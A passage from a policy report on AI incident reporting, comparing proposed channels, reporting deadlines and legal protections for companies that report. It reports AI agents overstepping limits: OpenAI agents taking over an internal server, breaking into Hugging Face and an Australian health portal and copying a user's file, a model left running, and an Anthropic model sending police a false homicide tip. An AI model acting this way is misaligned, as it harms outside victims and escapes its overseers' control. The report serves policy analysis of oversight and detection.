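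SAFE would also cover certain near misses. Members would keep evidence such as prompts, records of what the agent did, and the credentials it used.

The deadlines depend on who needs the information:

| Recipient | Deadline |
|---|---|
| Affected organizations | As soon as possible |
| Customers whose data has credibly been exposed | 72 hours |
| SAFE, in confidence | Four business days |
| The public, where appropriate | 30 days for a preliminary report |
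| Update on repairs | 90 days |

OpenAI's report to SAFE on the Hugging Face breach would have been due on July 24, counting from July 20, which falls between the deadlines under New York's law and the European Code. The direct notice to victims is more useful in an emergency, because Hugging Face would not have had to wait for SAFE to read the report and pass it on.

SAFE would look for failures that recur at several companies and publish advice on preventing them. This advice could include tests and detection rules that defenders can use directly. The draft calls for independent governance so that no single company or part of the industry controls the findings.

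Government agencies could participate in SAFE as "non-controlling observers". It is unclear whether they would see individual reports or only SAFE's conclusions. An agency that saw only the conclusions might learn about a common weakness but not about an attack in progress. SAFE is also supposed to respect existing legal duties, so companies would still have to file any reports the law requires.

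SAFE is modeled on NASA's Aviation Safety Reporting System. In CircleID's *SAFE for Whom?*, a pilot who has used the NASA system explains that it felt safe to report a mistake there because the report went to a public institution with no power to punish anyone and no commercial interest in the result. SAFE would also have no power to punish companies, but many of its members would have commercial interests. Independent governance could reduce that problem, depending on who chose the board and paid for the staff.

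A more immediate weakness is that OpenAI and Anthropic did not belong to the alliance when it published the draft, as Channel Dive pointed out. Their models caused most of the known incidents of 2026. As a victim, Hugging Face could have reported the July breach to SAFE, but OpenAI would have had no duty to report what it knew.

The results of the request for comments are unclear. In early September, the alliance's website, *AI security has to be built in the open*, still listed SAFE as a current request for comments, and no final version seems to have followed. An Nvidia executive told Axios in August that there was "very little pushback", but that doesn't amount to a commitment to join.

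In mid-September, OpenAI announced its own framework for reporting misalignment and disclosed six more incidents (Wheatley, 2026, *OpenAI unveils new framework for reporting 'AI misalignment'*). A company can start reporting more without waiting for the rest of the industry. But if every company writes its own framework, the reports may be no easier to compare than they are now.

### The planned AI-ISAC and other federal channels

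The federal government has been planning an information sharing and analysis center (ISAC) for AI since July 2025, when the president's AI Action Plan assigned the job to the Department of Homeland Security, the AI center at NIST and the Office of the National Cyber Director. Existing ISACs mostly serve a single sector, such as banking or energy. The AI-ISAC would be the first for a specific technology, which makes sense because a flaw in one model can affect customers in many sectors.

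In February 2026, Nick Andersen, a senior CISA official, described the status of the AI information-sharing center as an "ongoing policy dialogue", according to Nextgov's *AI info-sharing center is in development, CISA official says* (2026). Cybersecurity Dive reported that Andersen told reporters a draft memo was going through the agencies and that there was no timeline. CISA does not seem to have announced a launch since then.

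Andersen said the government wanted to get the center right so that industry would not feel it needed "a separate, parallel group". Six months later, companies proposed SAFE. A separate organization had already started using the name AI-ISAC in October 2025, when it announced its opening at Kennedy Space Center in *Artificial Intelligence Information Sharing & Analysis Center Launches* (AI-ISAC, 2025). A company that wanted to report an incident to "the AI-ISAC" would have to specify which one it meant.

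The government moved faster on software vulnerabilities. In July 2026, the White House launched Gold Eagle, the clearinghouse Trump had ordered in June. AI developers and providers of essential services can use it to share information about flaws that AI has found and avoid duplicating work, according to Insurance Journal's *US to Launch AI and Cybersecurity Coordination Group, White House Says* (2026).

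When Gold Eagle launched, the White House had not specified which agency would run it day to day, how it would protect sensitive data or how it would work with CISA's existing programs, according to SC Media's *White House launches AI-backed Gold Eagle initiative for cybersecurity vulnerability coordination* (2026). Experts thought that the government was overselling Gold Eagle but that it could help organizations decide what to fix first, according to Geller's *AI-powered vulnerability clearinghouse faces deep skepticism, major challenges* (2026).

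CISA seems the obvious agency to run these channels because it already has relationships with infrastructure operators, and its 2025 playbook gives companies a voluntary way to report. But the White House left CISA out when it announced its AI task force, which will coordinate the government's dealings with AI companies and infrastructure operators. Experts warned that the task force could have trouble working with those operators as a result (Geller, 2026, *As the White House touts its AI task force*).

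An August 2026 report urged the government to designate AI as a critical infrastructure sector with CISA as its lead agency (Johnson, 2026, *The push to designate AI as the next critical infrastructure sector*). That would make it clearer which agency an AI company should call, but CISA would also need enough staff to respond. In February, it was still trying to rebuild its depleted workforce.

On November 12, the task force also discussed how to encourage banks, energy companies and emergency services to report AI-powered attacks, according to EconoTimes' *AI Task Force Weighs Reporting* (2026). If those reports went to the same body as the AI companies' reports, an analyst could match a victim's report with the AI company's report of the same incident.

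### A clearinghouse for dangerous capabilities

Proposals for a federal hub predate the incidents of 2026. In June 2024, *Coordinated Disclosure of Dual-Use Capabilities*, by O'Brien, Ee and colleagues, suggested a clearinghouse for information about capabilities that people could use for both harm and defense. The proposal was loosely modeled on how security researchers report software flaws privately so that someone can fix them before the public finds out.

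The process has three roles:

1. A "finder", such as an AI developer or an independent researcher, discovers that a model has a worrying capability and reports it.
2. A "coordinator" in the government decides which reports are important and passes them on.
3. "Defenders", mainly government agencies responsible for particular risks, analyze the capability and prepare for it.

For example, a company might discover before release that its model is unusually good at hacking. Through the clearinghouse, the company and the government could use the model to find weaknesses in critical infrastructure and fix them before attackers had similar tools.

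This system could give an agency more warning than an incident report, because a company can notice a capability before anyone uses it. But it requires the company to judge which capabilities are dangerous, and many of the experts O'Brien and colleagues interviewed thought the existing definitions were too vague. Companies might then report far too much for fear of liability, or too little if they doubted that a safe harbor would cover them.

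O'Brien and colleagues wanted Congress to choose the coordinator and strengthen the reporting requirements. They also wanted the government to decide in advance which agency would lead the response to each kind of risk. They described the clearinghouse as "a floor (rather than a ceiling)" for information-sharing. In that respect it resembles a baseline, although a capability triggers it rather than an incident.

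### A center for classified information

In *Before the Next Mythos Moment* (July 2026), Rebecca Hersman proposed an AI Threat Fusion Center that would share classified information in both directions. Hersman is a researcher at GovAI and a former director of the Defense Threat Reduction Agency, which works to counter weapons of mass destruction.

The proposal followed a dispute over Anthropic's Mythos 5 and Fable 5 models. On June 12, the government forced the company to withdraw them because of a jailbreak that Anthropic considered narrow. Access resumed on June 30. Hersman compares the episode to a "pickup game", in which the government and the company had to invent the rules as they went because they had no agreed process or shared set of facts.

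At the proposed center, AI companies could describe suspicious users, dangerous prompts and evidence of foreign misuse, but would not hand over identifiable user logs or trade secrets. Intelligence agencies could tell the companies what real attackers were trying to do, which would help the companies design safeguards and tests. For example, a company might notice several users asking related questions about a pathogen but not recognize a pattern that an intelligence agency already associated with a weapons program.

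Hersman would start with biological threats, because channels for sharing information about cyberattacks are already more developed. The center would also test models using classified knowledge. Companies and the government would govern it jointly, and firewalls would keep regulators and law enforcement from using the shared data to punish companies.

Secrecy would limit who could benefit from a classified center. Staff would need security clearances, which are slow to obtain and would go only to US citizens. AI companies employ many people from other countries. Hersman suggests writing versions of reports at lower classification levels so that more people can read them. Even so, a classified center would be a poor first contact for an incident like the RubyGems attack, because volunteers and small companies needed a warning they could read immediately.

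The center would also face legal obstacles. Export-control laws restrict the sharing of information that could help someone build certain weapons, so a company that reported a dangerous finding could face civil or criminal penalties. Pooling information among competitors may also raise antitrust concerns. A formal center could clarify who may receive which information, and could combine anonymized data itself so that the companies do not exchange it directly. Hersman thinks some of the export restrictions may still require a change in the law.

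*After Mythos*, a playbook from the AI policy think tank IAPS, instead proposes making the Office of the Director of National Intelligence the hub for AI risk information, working with NIST's AI center. This might be quicker than building a new institution, especially since the director already helps lead the White House task force. But an intelligence office would still need a way to get unclassified warnings to the public.

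### Sharing confidential reports between states

Governments could also make better use of reports that companies already have to file. In *New York Could Share Frontier AI Safety Reports Nationwide Without New Legislation*, Narayan (2026) suggests that New York share confidential reports with other states through an existing platform for financial regulators. The state's AI office is part of its Department of Financial Services, which already works with regulators elsewhere.

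The main legal advantage of this approach is that sharing could begin without a new law. States would also not have to build a secure system from scratch. A state without its own frontier AI law could learn about an incident that affected its residents, even though it could not require the developer to report it.

However, several legal limits would remain:

- The platform could carry only what New York receives, so the law's narrow trigger and short list of contents would still apply.
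- Confidentiality could still depend on the law in the state that receives a report. California's exemption from its own public-records law, for example, does not bind another state.
- Seeing a report would not give a state any new power to investigate the company or order it to act.
- If Congress overrode the states' reporting laws, as the FRONTIER Act would, New York might have no new reports to share.

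New York's law does not take effect until January 2027, so there is nothing to share under it yet. But the idea would take fewer resources to carry out than most of the others, and it would reduce the risk that a useful report stays in one state's files.

### How the channels compare

Only the Frontier Model Forum's agreement and Gold Eagle have started operating. The rest of the table describes plans.

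| Channel | Who takes part | What they share | How fast | Who controls the findings | Would a regulator see them? |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Frontier Model Forum agreement | Six AI companies | Flaws, threats and dangerous capabilities | No published deadline | The companies, within agreed uses | Not through the agreement, as of May 2026 |
| SAFE | Developers, users of AI, cloud providers, researchers and others | Incidents and near misses | Four business days | An independent body | Possibly, as an observer |
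| AI-ISAC | AI companies and infrastructure operators | Security threats | Undecided | Undecided | Undecided |
| Gold Eagle | AI developers, essential services and federal agencies | Software flaws | No published deadline | Unclear | Unclear |
| AI Threat Fusion Center | AI companies and security agencies | Classified threats and suspicious use | No fixed deadline | Companies and government together | Not for use in punishing companies |
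| Dual-use clearinghouse | Developers, researchers and agencies | Dangerous capabilities | Before the public learns of them | A government coordinator | If it is one of the defenders |
| Platform for US states | State governments | Reports that companies have filed | After filing | State agencies | Yes |

### Industry body, security agency or regulator?

An industry body has the best access to technical skill, and companies may find it easier to trust. An engineer doesn't need a lawyer's approval to ask an engineer at another company whether a strange pattern in the logs looks familiar. The Forum's agreement suggests competitors will share at least some sensitive information if the rules are clear.

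An industry body can't make a company join or tell the whole truth, and it can't order anyone to stop a dangerous test. If its members keep the findings to themselves, the public has to trust the companies whose failures it is trying to understand. These bodies are better suited to handling near misses and general lessons than to being the only recipient of a serious incident report.

A security agency is better suited to emergencies. It can compare a report with intelligence that companies don't have and protect details that would help an attacker. If it has staff on duty and contacts at likely targets, it can also send warnings quickly. CISA fits this role better than an intelligence agency because its job includes warning the organizations that run critical infrastructure.

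The drawback of using a security agency is that it may withhold information that should be shared. An intelligence agency, for example, may want to watch an attacker or keep a software flaw for its own use when the victims would prefer an immediate warning. Outsiders may also be unable to tell whether the agency acted on a report. After the dispute over Mythos, some companies may wonder whether the agency will treat them as partners or use what they reveal to restrict their models.

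A regulator has authority that the others lack. The European AI Office, for instance, could ask for more than OpenAI and Anthropic had volunteered. A regulator can also require repairs and answer to elected officials for how it handled a case. But companies may involve their lawyers before writing to a regulator, and a financial or emergency-management office may have no one who can read an AI agent's logs.

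The best arrangement is probably for companies to send the first notice to a cybersecurity agency that can warn people, and for that agency to be required to give the regulator the facts it needs for oversight. An industry exchange could collect reports of near misses and study recurring failures. Companies would need only one form and one emergency contact, and the agencies would be responsible for passing the information on.

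This would work only if the agencies had deadlines too. A rule that applied only to OpenAI would not have shortened the five days Services Australia took to tell the country's cyber agency.

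## Would companies report candidly if a report could be used against them?

Hoefer points out that a candid incident report may describe what failed, when the company discovered it, what its engineers knew and which safeguards fell short. Other developers could use those details to prevent another incident, but a plaintiff, regulator or prosecutor could also use them against the company to establish what it knew and when.

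OpenAI's August account of the Hugging Face breach includes details such as the decision to let a test continue after the June 27 alarm. Another developer would want to know about this decision because its own staff might make the same one, but a lawyer suing OpenAI could present it as carelessness.

OpenAI published these facts anyway, but by then state attorneys general had told it to preserve its records and members of Congress were asking questions. Candor is harder in a first report, because the company may be the only one that knows about the incident.

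Fear of liability may lead companies to file a vague report more often than to file none. California's law makes vague reports easy to file, since a very brief description is enough to comply.

### Which risks does a company face?

A company that reports an incident faces several risks, and a protection against one may do nothing about another.

| Risk | Possible protection | What exists now |
|---|---|---|
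| Fines | A safe harbor, or a ban on using the report in enforcement | A federal ban that covers some technical data |
| Civil suits | Limits on using the report in court | Federal protection from suits over sharing the data, but not over the incident |
| Criminal charges | Limits on what prosecutors can use | Very little |
| Loss of trade secrets | Exemption from public-records laws | Federal exemption for some technical data, and California's exemption for incident reports |
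| Harm to reputation | Anonymized publication | California publishes only combined figures |
| Leaks that help attackers | Encryption, and limits on who may see the report | CISA's encrypted web form, and markings that restrict distribution |

A company could face criminal charges if its own AI agents hack into a system. LawAI thinks prosecutors have a plausible argument for applying the Computer Fraud and Abuse Act, the main US law against hacking, although courts would first have to resolve difficult questions about intent and corporate responsibility. It wants prosecutors to test the argument and Congress to extend the law to developers who recklessly cause unauthorized access through AI agents.

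That could help victims, but it would give companies another reason to leave early warnings out of their reports. Recklessness usually means somebody knew about a risk and ignored it, and a description of the June 27 alarm might help prove that. A regulator's promise not to fine the company would not stop a prosecutor from bringing charges.

It is also hard to keep a reporting company anonymous, because there are only a few frontier developers and their incidents can be distinctive. If an agency reported that about 700 agents had attacked a platform for AI models, most people in the industry would know which company it meant.

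### What does US federal law protect?

CISA's *AI Cybersecurity Collaboration Playbook* (2025) relies on the Cybersecurity Information Sharing Act of 2015 for its legal protections. When a company voluntarily gives the government information that qualifies under the Act:

- The company does not give up legal privilege, such as its right to keep conversations with its lawyers confidential.
- Its proprietary information stays protected.
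- The information is exempt from the Freedom of Information Act, and from similar state laws if the company shares it with a state.
- Regulators cannot use it in enforcement.
- The company has protection from liability for sharing it through the Department of Homeland Security's process.

However, the Act covers only "cyber threat indicators" and "defensive measures", which are roughly technical facts about an attack or weakness and ways of stopping it. According to the playbook, the Act covers AI-related information only if it fits one of those categories. The playbook itself excludes AI safety topics, such as risks to life, health or property.

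In the Hugging Face case, the Act would probably have covered the flaw in JFrog's software and the network addresses the agents used, but probably not the decision to continue the test after an alarm. The false tip to the Philadelphia police involved no hacking, so a report on it might have contained nothing that the Act covered.

The Act therefore protects a first notice better than a final report. A company can safely share the technical facts that defenders need in the first few hours, but it has much less protection when it explains why its own controls failed.

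The liability protection also covers only the sharing itself. People can't sue a company for sharing the data, but Hugging Face could still sue OpenAI over the break-in. The Act also lets the government use shared data to prosecute certain crimes, including violations of the Computer Fraud and Abuse Act. That provision is reassuring for a bank reporting an attack by a stranger, but less so for a developer reporting an attack by its own agents.

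As of December 5, 2026, the Act was in force but due to expire on December 11 under a law approved in September, according to EconoTimes. It had already lapsed for several weeks in the fall of 2025. Banks, utilities and other industries want Congress to extend the protections through 2035 in the annual defense bill (DiMolfetta, 2026, *Industry groups urge Congress to renew cyber threat-sharing law through defense authorization*). Their coalition includes 35 industry groups (DiMolfetta, 2026, *Companies warn cyber threat sharing could suffer without new legal protections*).

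Bloomberg Government's *Trump Cuts Imperil Private Sector Cybersecurity Cooperation* quotes Carole House, a former White House cybersecurity adviser, as saying that removing the liability protection "would be devastating". Companies also value the Act because it protects defensive monitoring that might otherwise break wiretapping laws, according to Reuters' *Trump's AI task force met Thursday, discussed AI-powered cyberattacks* (2026). Without that protection, some companies might monitor less and detect fewer attacks to report.

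Data that a company shares before the Act expires stays protected afterwards. But a company deciding in early December whether to join a sharing agreement can't know if the Act will cover what it shares in January. Short extensions are a poor basis for a baseline because companies need to know the rules in advance.

### What do the states and the EU protect?

California's SB 53 exempts incident reports from public-records requests, and the public gets only an annual summary of combined data. The state can still pass a report to the governor, the legislature, the federal government and appropriate state agencies. The attorney general, who enforces SB 53, can also see the reports. In Illinois, companies will have to send reports directly to the attorney general. Neither state's rules would reassure a company worried mainly about enforcement.

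SB 53 also does not let the state share a report with other developers that may have the same problem. This protects the reporting company's secrets, but its competitors may stay exposed to a flaw the state already knows about. LawAI wants California to send those developers confidential alerts and publish anonymized findings, once a year and whenever they are urgent.

Under the EU's Code of Practice, reporting a serious incident is not an admission of wrongdoing, so the report itself doesn't lead to a fine or liability. However, the Commission could investigate the facts in the report and fine the company if they showed it had broken the rules.

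LawAI suggests that the EU could go further with a safe harbor like those in aviation. It also proposes a softer version, in which the AI Office would treat companies that report all their incidents as acting in good faith, and would focus on monitoring rather than punishing them. The office could do this through guidance, without a new law. It would be hard to check that a company has reported everything, especially when the company itself may not know about an incident, as with RubyGems.

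### The November 2026 call to limit liability

On November 12, 2026, the White House's AI task force urged federal agencies to be more lenient with companies that report security incidents. An unnamed official said the task force wanted agencies to cap penalties for at least the next 12 months, according to 金融界. The task force argued that agencies' standards for taking action after a cybersecurity incident might be out of date and discourage companies from sharing important information.

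A newsletter from the Center for Strategic and International Studies, a Washington think tank, describes the recommendation similarly, according to a summary in Newsroom America's *Media Monitor* (2026). Agencies would give at least 12 months of "regulatory flexibility" to companies that voluntarily reported vulnerabilities and incidents in good faith. The task force also wanted clearer reporting requirements with less overlap.

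Accounts differ on whom this would protect. 金融界 describes it as an incentive for AI developers. Reuters, citing an administration spokesperson, describes a discussion about protecting critical infrastructure providers, such as banks and energy companies. The think tank's newsletter refers to companies affected by AI-driven cyberattacks.

A bank that reports a break-in is usually a victim, but an AI developer may be reporting damage that its own model did to somebody else, so the case for leniency is stronger for the bank. If the policy covers only victims, it would have protected Hugging Face in July but not OpenAI, which had more of the missing information.

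The recommendation also differed sharply in tone from the task force's October warning to developers. Days after the companies signed the White House accord, the Federal Trade Commission hinted that it might take legal action against AI companies over unsafe products. Its chairman, Andrew Ferguson, is on the task force and attended the November meeting. A company might reasonably wait to see which approach lasts.

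EconoTimes noted the day after the meeting that Reuters had described a discussion of options, not an adopted rule or new legal protection. Even if federal agencies follow the recommendation, it won't bind state attorneys general or private plaintiffs. The 12-month period is also a problem because regulators and courts often deal with an incident years after it happens. A company would need to know that a report it filed in 2027 would still be protected in 2029.

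The word "voluntarily" could also limit the protection. If the reporting standards that Emil Michael is working on became mandatory, a company that followed them might no longer be reporting voluntarily. Agencies could avoid this by stating that the protection covers required reports too.

### How aviation protects people who report

Aviation offers several models for voluntary reporting. The Federal Aviation Administration (FAA) has at least eight such programs for different groups of workers, including pilots, flight attendants and technicians, according to *Designing Incident Reporting Systems for Harms from General-Purpose AI*.

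The best-known program that protects people who report their own mistakes is the Aviation Safety Reporting System, which NASA has run since 1976. The FAA had started a similar program a year earlier but decided that people would trust it more if another agency handled the reports. A pilot who makes a mistake can send NASA an account of it. NASA removes the pilot's name and returns a dated slip that proves the pilot filed a report. The FAA generally can't use the report to punish the pilot.

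If the FAA learns about the mistake in another way, it can still find that the pilot broke a rule. But it will not impose a fine or suspend the pilot's license if the pilot:

- broke the rule inadvertently
- sent the report within ten days of the violation, or of when the pilot knew or should have known about it
- has no other violation on record from the past five years.

The protection does not cover crimes, accidents, or cases that show a pilot is unqualified or incompetent. NASA passes reports of crimes and accidents to the authorities with the names still attached.

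The FAA also has a disclosure program for companies, which is a closer match for AI developers. An airline can avoid a fine for an inadvertent violation if it tells the FAA before the agency finds out some other way, stops the violation immediately, and carries out a lasting fix that the FAA accepts.

The National Transportation Safety Board investigates transportation accidents, and federal law bars people from using its reports in lawsuits for damages. The board can therefore state its conclusions about an accident's cause without deciding who pays. Courts can still hear the facts its investigators collected, so an injured passenger does not lose that evidence.

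If the ten-day rule had applied to AI, it would have excluded OpenAI's report on the Australian health portal, because the company waited almost four weeks after finding the breach. OpenAI's notice to Hugging Face would have been in time, since it came on the day OpenAI made the connection. It is more debatable whether the violation was inadvertent, because OpenAI did not intend its agents to attack anyone but chose to continue testing after the warnings.

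Ten days is also too long for some AI incidents. OpenAI discovered the takeover of its internal server on July 5, so it would have had until July 15 to report it. By then, the agents had broken into Hugging Face. A safe harbor for AI companies would need a shorter deadline for the first notice but could allow more time for the explanation.

The phrase "should have known" is worth copying. If the deadline starts only when a company discovers an incident, a company can avoid the deadline by not checking its logs. LawAI proposes a related rule for California that would require companies to maintain reasonable procedures for detecting incidents.

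Aviation's main reporting programs also protect individuals, whereas the laws on frontier AI require reports from companies. An engineer who let a test continue may worry more about losing their job than about the company being fined. A confidential channel for employees could give an agency facts that a company's lawyers might remove from its report.

### The case against protection

The simplest objection is that a safe harbor can reward negligence. In 2007, Southwest Airlines told the FAA that it had missed required inspections for cracks on 46 planes. The reporting program required the airline to stop the violation immediately, but the FAA inspector who accepted the disclosure did not enforce that condition, and the planes made more than 1,400 further flights before the airline finished the inspections. A year later, after FAA employees had complained, the agency proposed a $10.2 million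 fine.

Alan Butler of the Electronic Privacy Information Center, a civil liberties group, opposes a Senate bill that would limit technology companies' liability for cybersecurity failures and states' power to take action against them. In *Now is Not the Time to Limit Cyber Liability and State Enforcement*, Butler argues that the bill could make a bad problem much worse, because AI systems are helping people discover software vulnerabilities at an alarming rate. Although the bill deals with telecommunications, the same concern applies to reports from AI developers, since a company that expects to pay less for a breach has less reason to prevent one.

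Legal protection for reports can also weaken victims' claims. The agents that broke into Hugging Face copied at least one user's private file. To win a lawsuit, that user might need to show that OpenAI had ignored earlier warnings, and OpenAI's own report would be the easiest way to show it. A rule that kept the report out of court would help OpenAI by making the claim harder to prove for a user who had no part in the test.

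The public loses information too. SB 53's annual summaries may contain very little information, because few incidents meet the state's threshold. If California received one report in a year, the state could reveal almost nothing without making the company easy to identify. Outside researchers, journalists and victims uncovered some of the most important facts about the 2026 incidents, and secrecy rules would not have stopped them. But companies might publish less if they could say they had already informed an agency in confidence.

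These objections are stronger against broad immunity than against a rule that protects only the report and leaves the underlying evidence available. Under such a rule, a court could still order OpenAI to produce its logs, emails and test settings, and OpenAI could not make a fact secret by putting it in a report. But a small victim might not be able to afford experts to go through thousands of log entries. Lawmakers could reduce that problem by requiring companies to notify victims directly of when the incident happened and what it affected, and letting victims use that notice in court.

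### Protection with conditions

Lawmakers could also make companies earn the protection. A company might qualify only if it:

- sends the first notice on time
- fills in every required field, or marks it unknown and says when it expects an answer
- sends updates when the facts change
- preserves the evidence
- notifies the victims
- fixes the problem before restarting the test.

A company would lose the protection if it lied or hid something important. Under these conditions, OpenAI would have needed to tell the agency promptly about the extra model it found still running on July 29.

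US cybersecurity policy offers some precedent for conditional protection. CISA's *Preliminary Considerations of Paths to Enable Improved Multi Directional Sharing of SCRI* (2025) examines how companies could share information about risks in their supply chains, such as a supplier they suspect of selling compromised equipment. It considers what due diligence a company should have to do before it is protected from liability.

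The conditions have to be clear enough for a company to know whether it qualifies. A deadline is easy to check, but "good faith" may be hard to judge while the company is still investigating. Completeness is also hard to judge, because an agency may not know what is missing until much later. One solution is to judge the report by what the company knew at the time, and to use the preserved evidence to check what it knew.

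A more basic problem is that learning and accountability require different rules. *Designing Incident Reporting Systems for Harms from General-Purpose AI* found that a single system rarely serves both goals, because companies won't volunteer information to a regulator if they expect a fine. It suggests governments may need separate systems, such as a voluntary one for learning and another that can lead to audits.

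One option is to give AI companies strong protection when they report near misses and less when they report serious incidents. A company that reported an internal server takeover in time would not be fined, which would encourage the kind of report that might have helped in early July. A company would have to report a break-in at another company, and reporting promptly would reduce its fine but not remove it. Neither rule would stop a victim from suing.

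If a cybersecurity agency receives the first notice and must pass the facts to a regulator, companies will treat the notice as if it went straight to the regulator. The law could let the regulator use those facts to order repairs or begin an investigation, but require other evidence, such as the company's logs, before it imposes a fine.

The value of a safe harbor also depends on the size of the penalty it removes. Relief from a European fine could persuade a large company to report more candidly, but relief from California's much smaller fine probably would not, because a lawsuit or lost customers could cost the company far more.

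## Would earlier reports let agencies respond faster?

Under a 72-hour reporting deadline, an agency would have learned of some of the 2026 incidents sooner, but the longest delays would have been only slightly shorter.

An Anthropic model sent the Philadelphia police a false tip on July 18, according to Mitchell's *Anthropic AI Sent Philadelphia Police a False Homicide Tip* (2026). Anthropic told the police about it on October 7, according to CBS News' *Philadelphia police says its unsolved murder website received "false homicide tip"* (2026), 81 days after the model sent the tip.

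Anthropic discovered the tip in late September. If that means between September 21 and 30, detection took 65 to 74 days and notification took another 7 to 16. A deadline of 72 hours after discovery would have cut the notification delay by 4 to 13 days but not the detection delay, so the police would still have waited at least 68 days. California's 15-day deadline would have shortened the wait by one day at most.

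The table gives the same calculation for the other two incidents with enough known dates. It assumes that OpenAI found the Australian breach on August 15, because the company has said only "mid-August".

| Incident | Event to first notice | Detection delay | Notification delay | Time a 72-hour deadline would have saved |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| False tip in Philadelphia | 81 days | 65–74 days | 7–16 days | 4–13 days |
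| Australian health portal | 84 days | About 58 days | About 26 days | About 23 days |
| Hugging Face | 9 days | 9 days | Same day | None |

The Hugging Face row counts OpenAI's notice to the victim. A report to an agency would have been due on July 23, two days after OpenAI told the public. That report could still have helped by naming the flawed software, which the public post didn't name.

These figures also apply only if the company had to report the incident. California's law did not cover the Hugging Face breach (Pho, 2026, *California’s first AI safety law didn’t cover the first rogue AI hacks*), so even a one-hour deadline would have made no difference.

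### What would shorten the detection delay?

The police had little chance of recognizing that an AI model had written the tip. According to ABC News' *Anthropic AI model made false tip in unsolved Philly murder* (2026), the model wrote, "I may have information regarding this case," which a human witness might also write. Anthropic was much better placed to notice because it could check what its own agents were sending to outside websites.

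That kind of check can be simple. If a company gives its agents a list of approved addresses, as the October federal guidance recommends, software can raise an alert whenever an agent submits a form to any other address, without anyone having to judge whether the contents are true. With an alert on July 18 and a 72-hour reporting deadline, the police would have received a warning by July 21.

LawAI's proposal that companies maintain reasonable procedures for detecting incidents would make some of this monitoring mandatory. Because "reasonable" is vague, lawmakers could add specific requirements, such as searching older logs after any escape. OpenAI found the Australian breach through such a search, about four weeks after it linked its agents to Hugging Face. With a two-week deadline for the search, it might have found the breach in early August.

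Monitoring also fails if staff let a test continue after an alarm, as OpenAI's did on June 27.

Agencies can also detect incidents sooner by taking reports from more people. *Designing Incident Reporting Systems for Harms from General-Purpose AI* cites a study estimating that the Federal Aviation Administration's systems captured 91% of collisions between aircraft and wildlife. Most reports came through one central system, but at least ten others contributed. Air traffic employees supplied 7% of the reports and added information to another 7%.

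Victims and outside researchers could do something similar for AI if they could report through an ordinary cybersecurity channel. RubyGems' operators could then have reported a flood of junk packages in May without knowing whose agents had sent them.

### What can nine other industries show?

*Designing Incident Reporting Systems*, a 2025 study by Kevin Wei and Lennart Heim, is the most systematic comparison with older reporting systems. It covers US systems for nuclear power, aviation, pesticides, pharmaceuticals, cybersecurity, dams, rail, workplace safety and healthcare.

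Wei and Heim chose industries with well-developed reporting, then reviewed the literature to build a framework with seven dimensions. They selected reporting systems from each industry and sorted them by those dimensions. The last column below shows California's law under their framework.

| Dimension | Options | California's SB 53 |
|---|---|---|
| Policy goal | Learning about safety, or accountability for harm | Some of each |
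| Who submits and receives reports | Companies, employees, users, victims, governments and others | Developers and the public report to the Office of Emergency Services |
| Type of incident | Safety, security or rights | Mostly safety, with some security |
| How far the risk has developed | Hazard, situation, near miss or harm | Mostly harm |
| Enforcement | Voluntary or mandatory | Mandatory for developers |
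| Anonymity | Open, confidential or anonymous | Confidential |
| Action after a report | Sharing, public disclosure, audit or regulatory action | Sharing within government, and yearly public totals |

In the fourth row, a hazard is a flaw in a system, and a situation is a flaw that the outside world can reach.

Wei and Heim suggest that reporting in stages may suit severe AI incidents. However, speed is not one of the seven dimensions, and they did not measure whether staged reporting had led to faster responses in any of the nine industries.

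Wei and Heim found that near-miss reporting is usually voluntary and often goes through the same system as reports of harm. They found agreement in the literature they reviewed that nobody should be punished for reporting their own near miss. They also found that near-miss systems need clear definitions and that reports need enough supporting detail for someone to learn from them.

Regulators usually receive mandatory reports, while agencies without regulatory power more often run voluntary systems. Companies and employees may trust these agencies more because they cannot impose penalties. Wei and Heim add that a regulator may not want to invite reports if it thinks many incidents will make it look bad. An AI company might therefore contact a non-regulator sooner, before its lawyers have finished reviewing the details, though Wei and Heim do not test this.

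Companies don't always join a voluntary reporting system, even when a trusted agency runs it. NASA runs aviation's confidential reporting system, which has received more than two million reports. It also runs a similar system for railroads, but only 23 of about 800 US railroad companies had joined by 2022, and some later left because they thought it was ineffective. Companies report more when the law requires it. By one estimate, 90% of the reports in MedWatch, the Food and Drug Administration's central database, come from manufacturers that are legally required to file them.

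This comparison shows people designing an AI reporting system which arrangements have lasted and how companies have avoided vague requirements. For example, when US rules did not make clear which documents about safety defects carmakers had to hand over, some carmakers denied that the problems were safety-related. One later recalled its vehicles for the same problems.

Wei and Heim's comparison cannot show that reporting makes agencies faster, because they deliberately picked industries with strong reporting systems and had no comparison group without reporting. They also did not weigh costs against benefits, and they left out security incidents in which outsiders compromise an AI system.

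AI incidents can also take longer to detect than incidents in some of these industries. When a plane crashes, people usually know within minutes, so most of the delay that a rule can remove comes after detection. But an AI agent can submit a form or copy a file without anyone noticing for months, and a deadline copied from aviation would leave most of that delay in place.

### Mandatory reporting of cyberattacks

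The closest parallel is the Cyber Incident Reporting for Critical Infrastructure Act (CIRCIA), which Congress passed in 2022. It will require covered organizations to report a qualifying incident to CISA within 72 hours of reasonably believing it occurred, and a ransom payment within 24 hours of making it (Mascellino, *CISA Expands Incident Reporting Form While CIRCIA Mandate Waits*, 2026). The law applies to a broad range of owners and operators in 16 critical infrastructure sectors (Covington, *CISA town halls signal key cyber rule changes ahead*, 2026).

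"Reasonably believing" is a good starting point for a deadline because the time to report would start running once a company strongly suspects a break-in, even if it hasn't yet determined what happened.

More than four years after Congress passed CIRCIA, its reporting rules are not in force, so nobody can yet measure whether the law speeds up responses. CISA proposed the rules in April 2024, missed an October 2025 deadline for finishing them, and held town halls to gather more comments. It sent the final rule to the White House on October 1, 2026, and the rule was still under review on November 10. Until it takes effect, only federal civilian agencies have to report incidents to CISA.

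CIRCIA also puts the duty to report mainly on victims. If an AI agent broke into a hospital's network, the hospital might have to report the attack, but the agent's developer might not. CISA could learn about the attack quickly without knowing whose agent had done it. Hugging Face had the same problem in July.

State data breach laws have been in force for longer, and researchers have measured some of their effects. Wei and Heim cite a 2023 study by Kesari, which found that requiring companies to report breaches to state attorneys general reduced consumer complaints of identity theft by 10.1% on average.

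This is encouraging, but it measures harm, not response time. One possible explanation is that companies protected their data better to avoid having to report a breach. If so, mandatory reporting for AI could be worthwhile even if agencies didn't respond faster.

Kesari's study also shows that a reporting law can fail if it badly defines which incidents companies must report. Some states did not require companies to report a breach if the stolen data was encrypted, and companies stayed silent even when the thief had also taken the encryption key. In states that closed this loophole, complaints about data breaches fell by 13.1%. California's exception for deception during certain AI evaluations could create a similar problem, because developers often discover dangerous behavior in tests.

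### Can agencies handle the reports?

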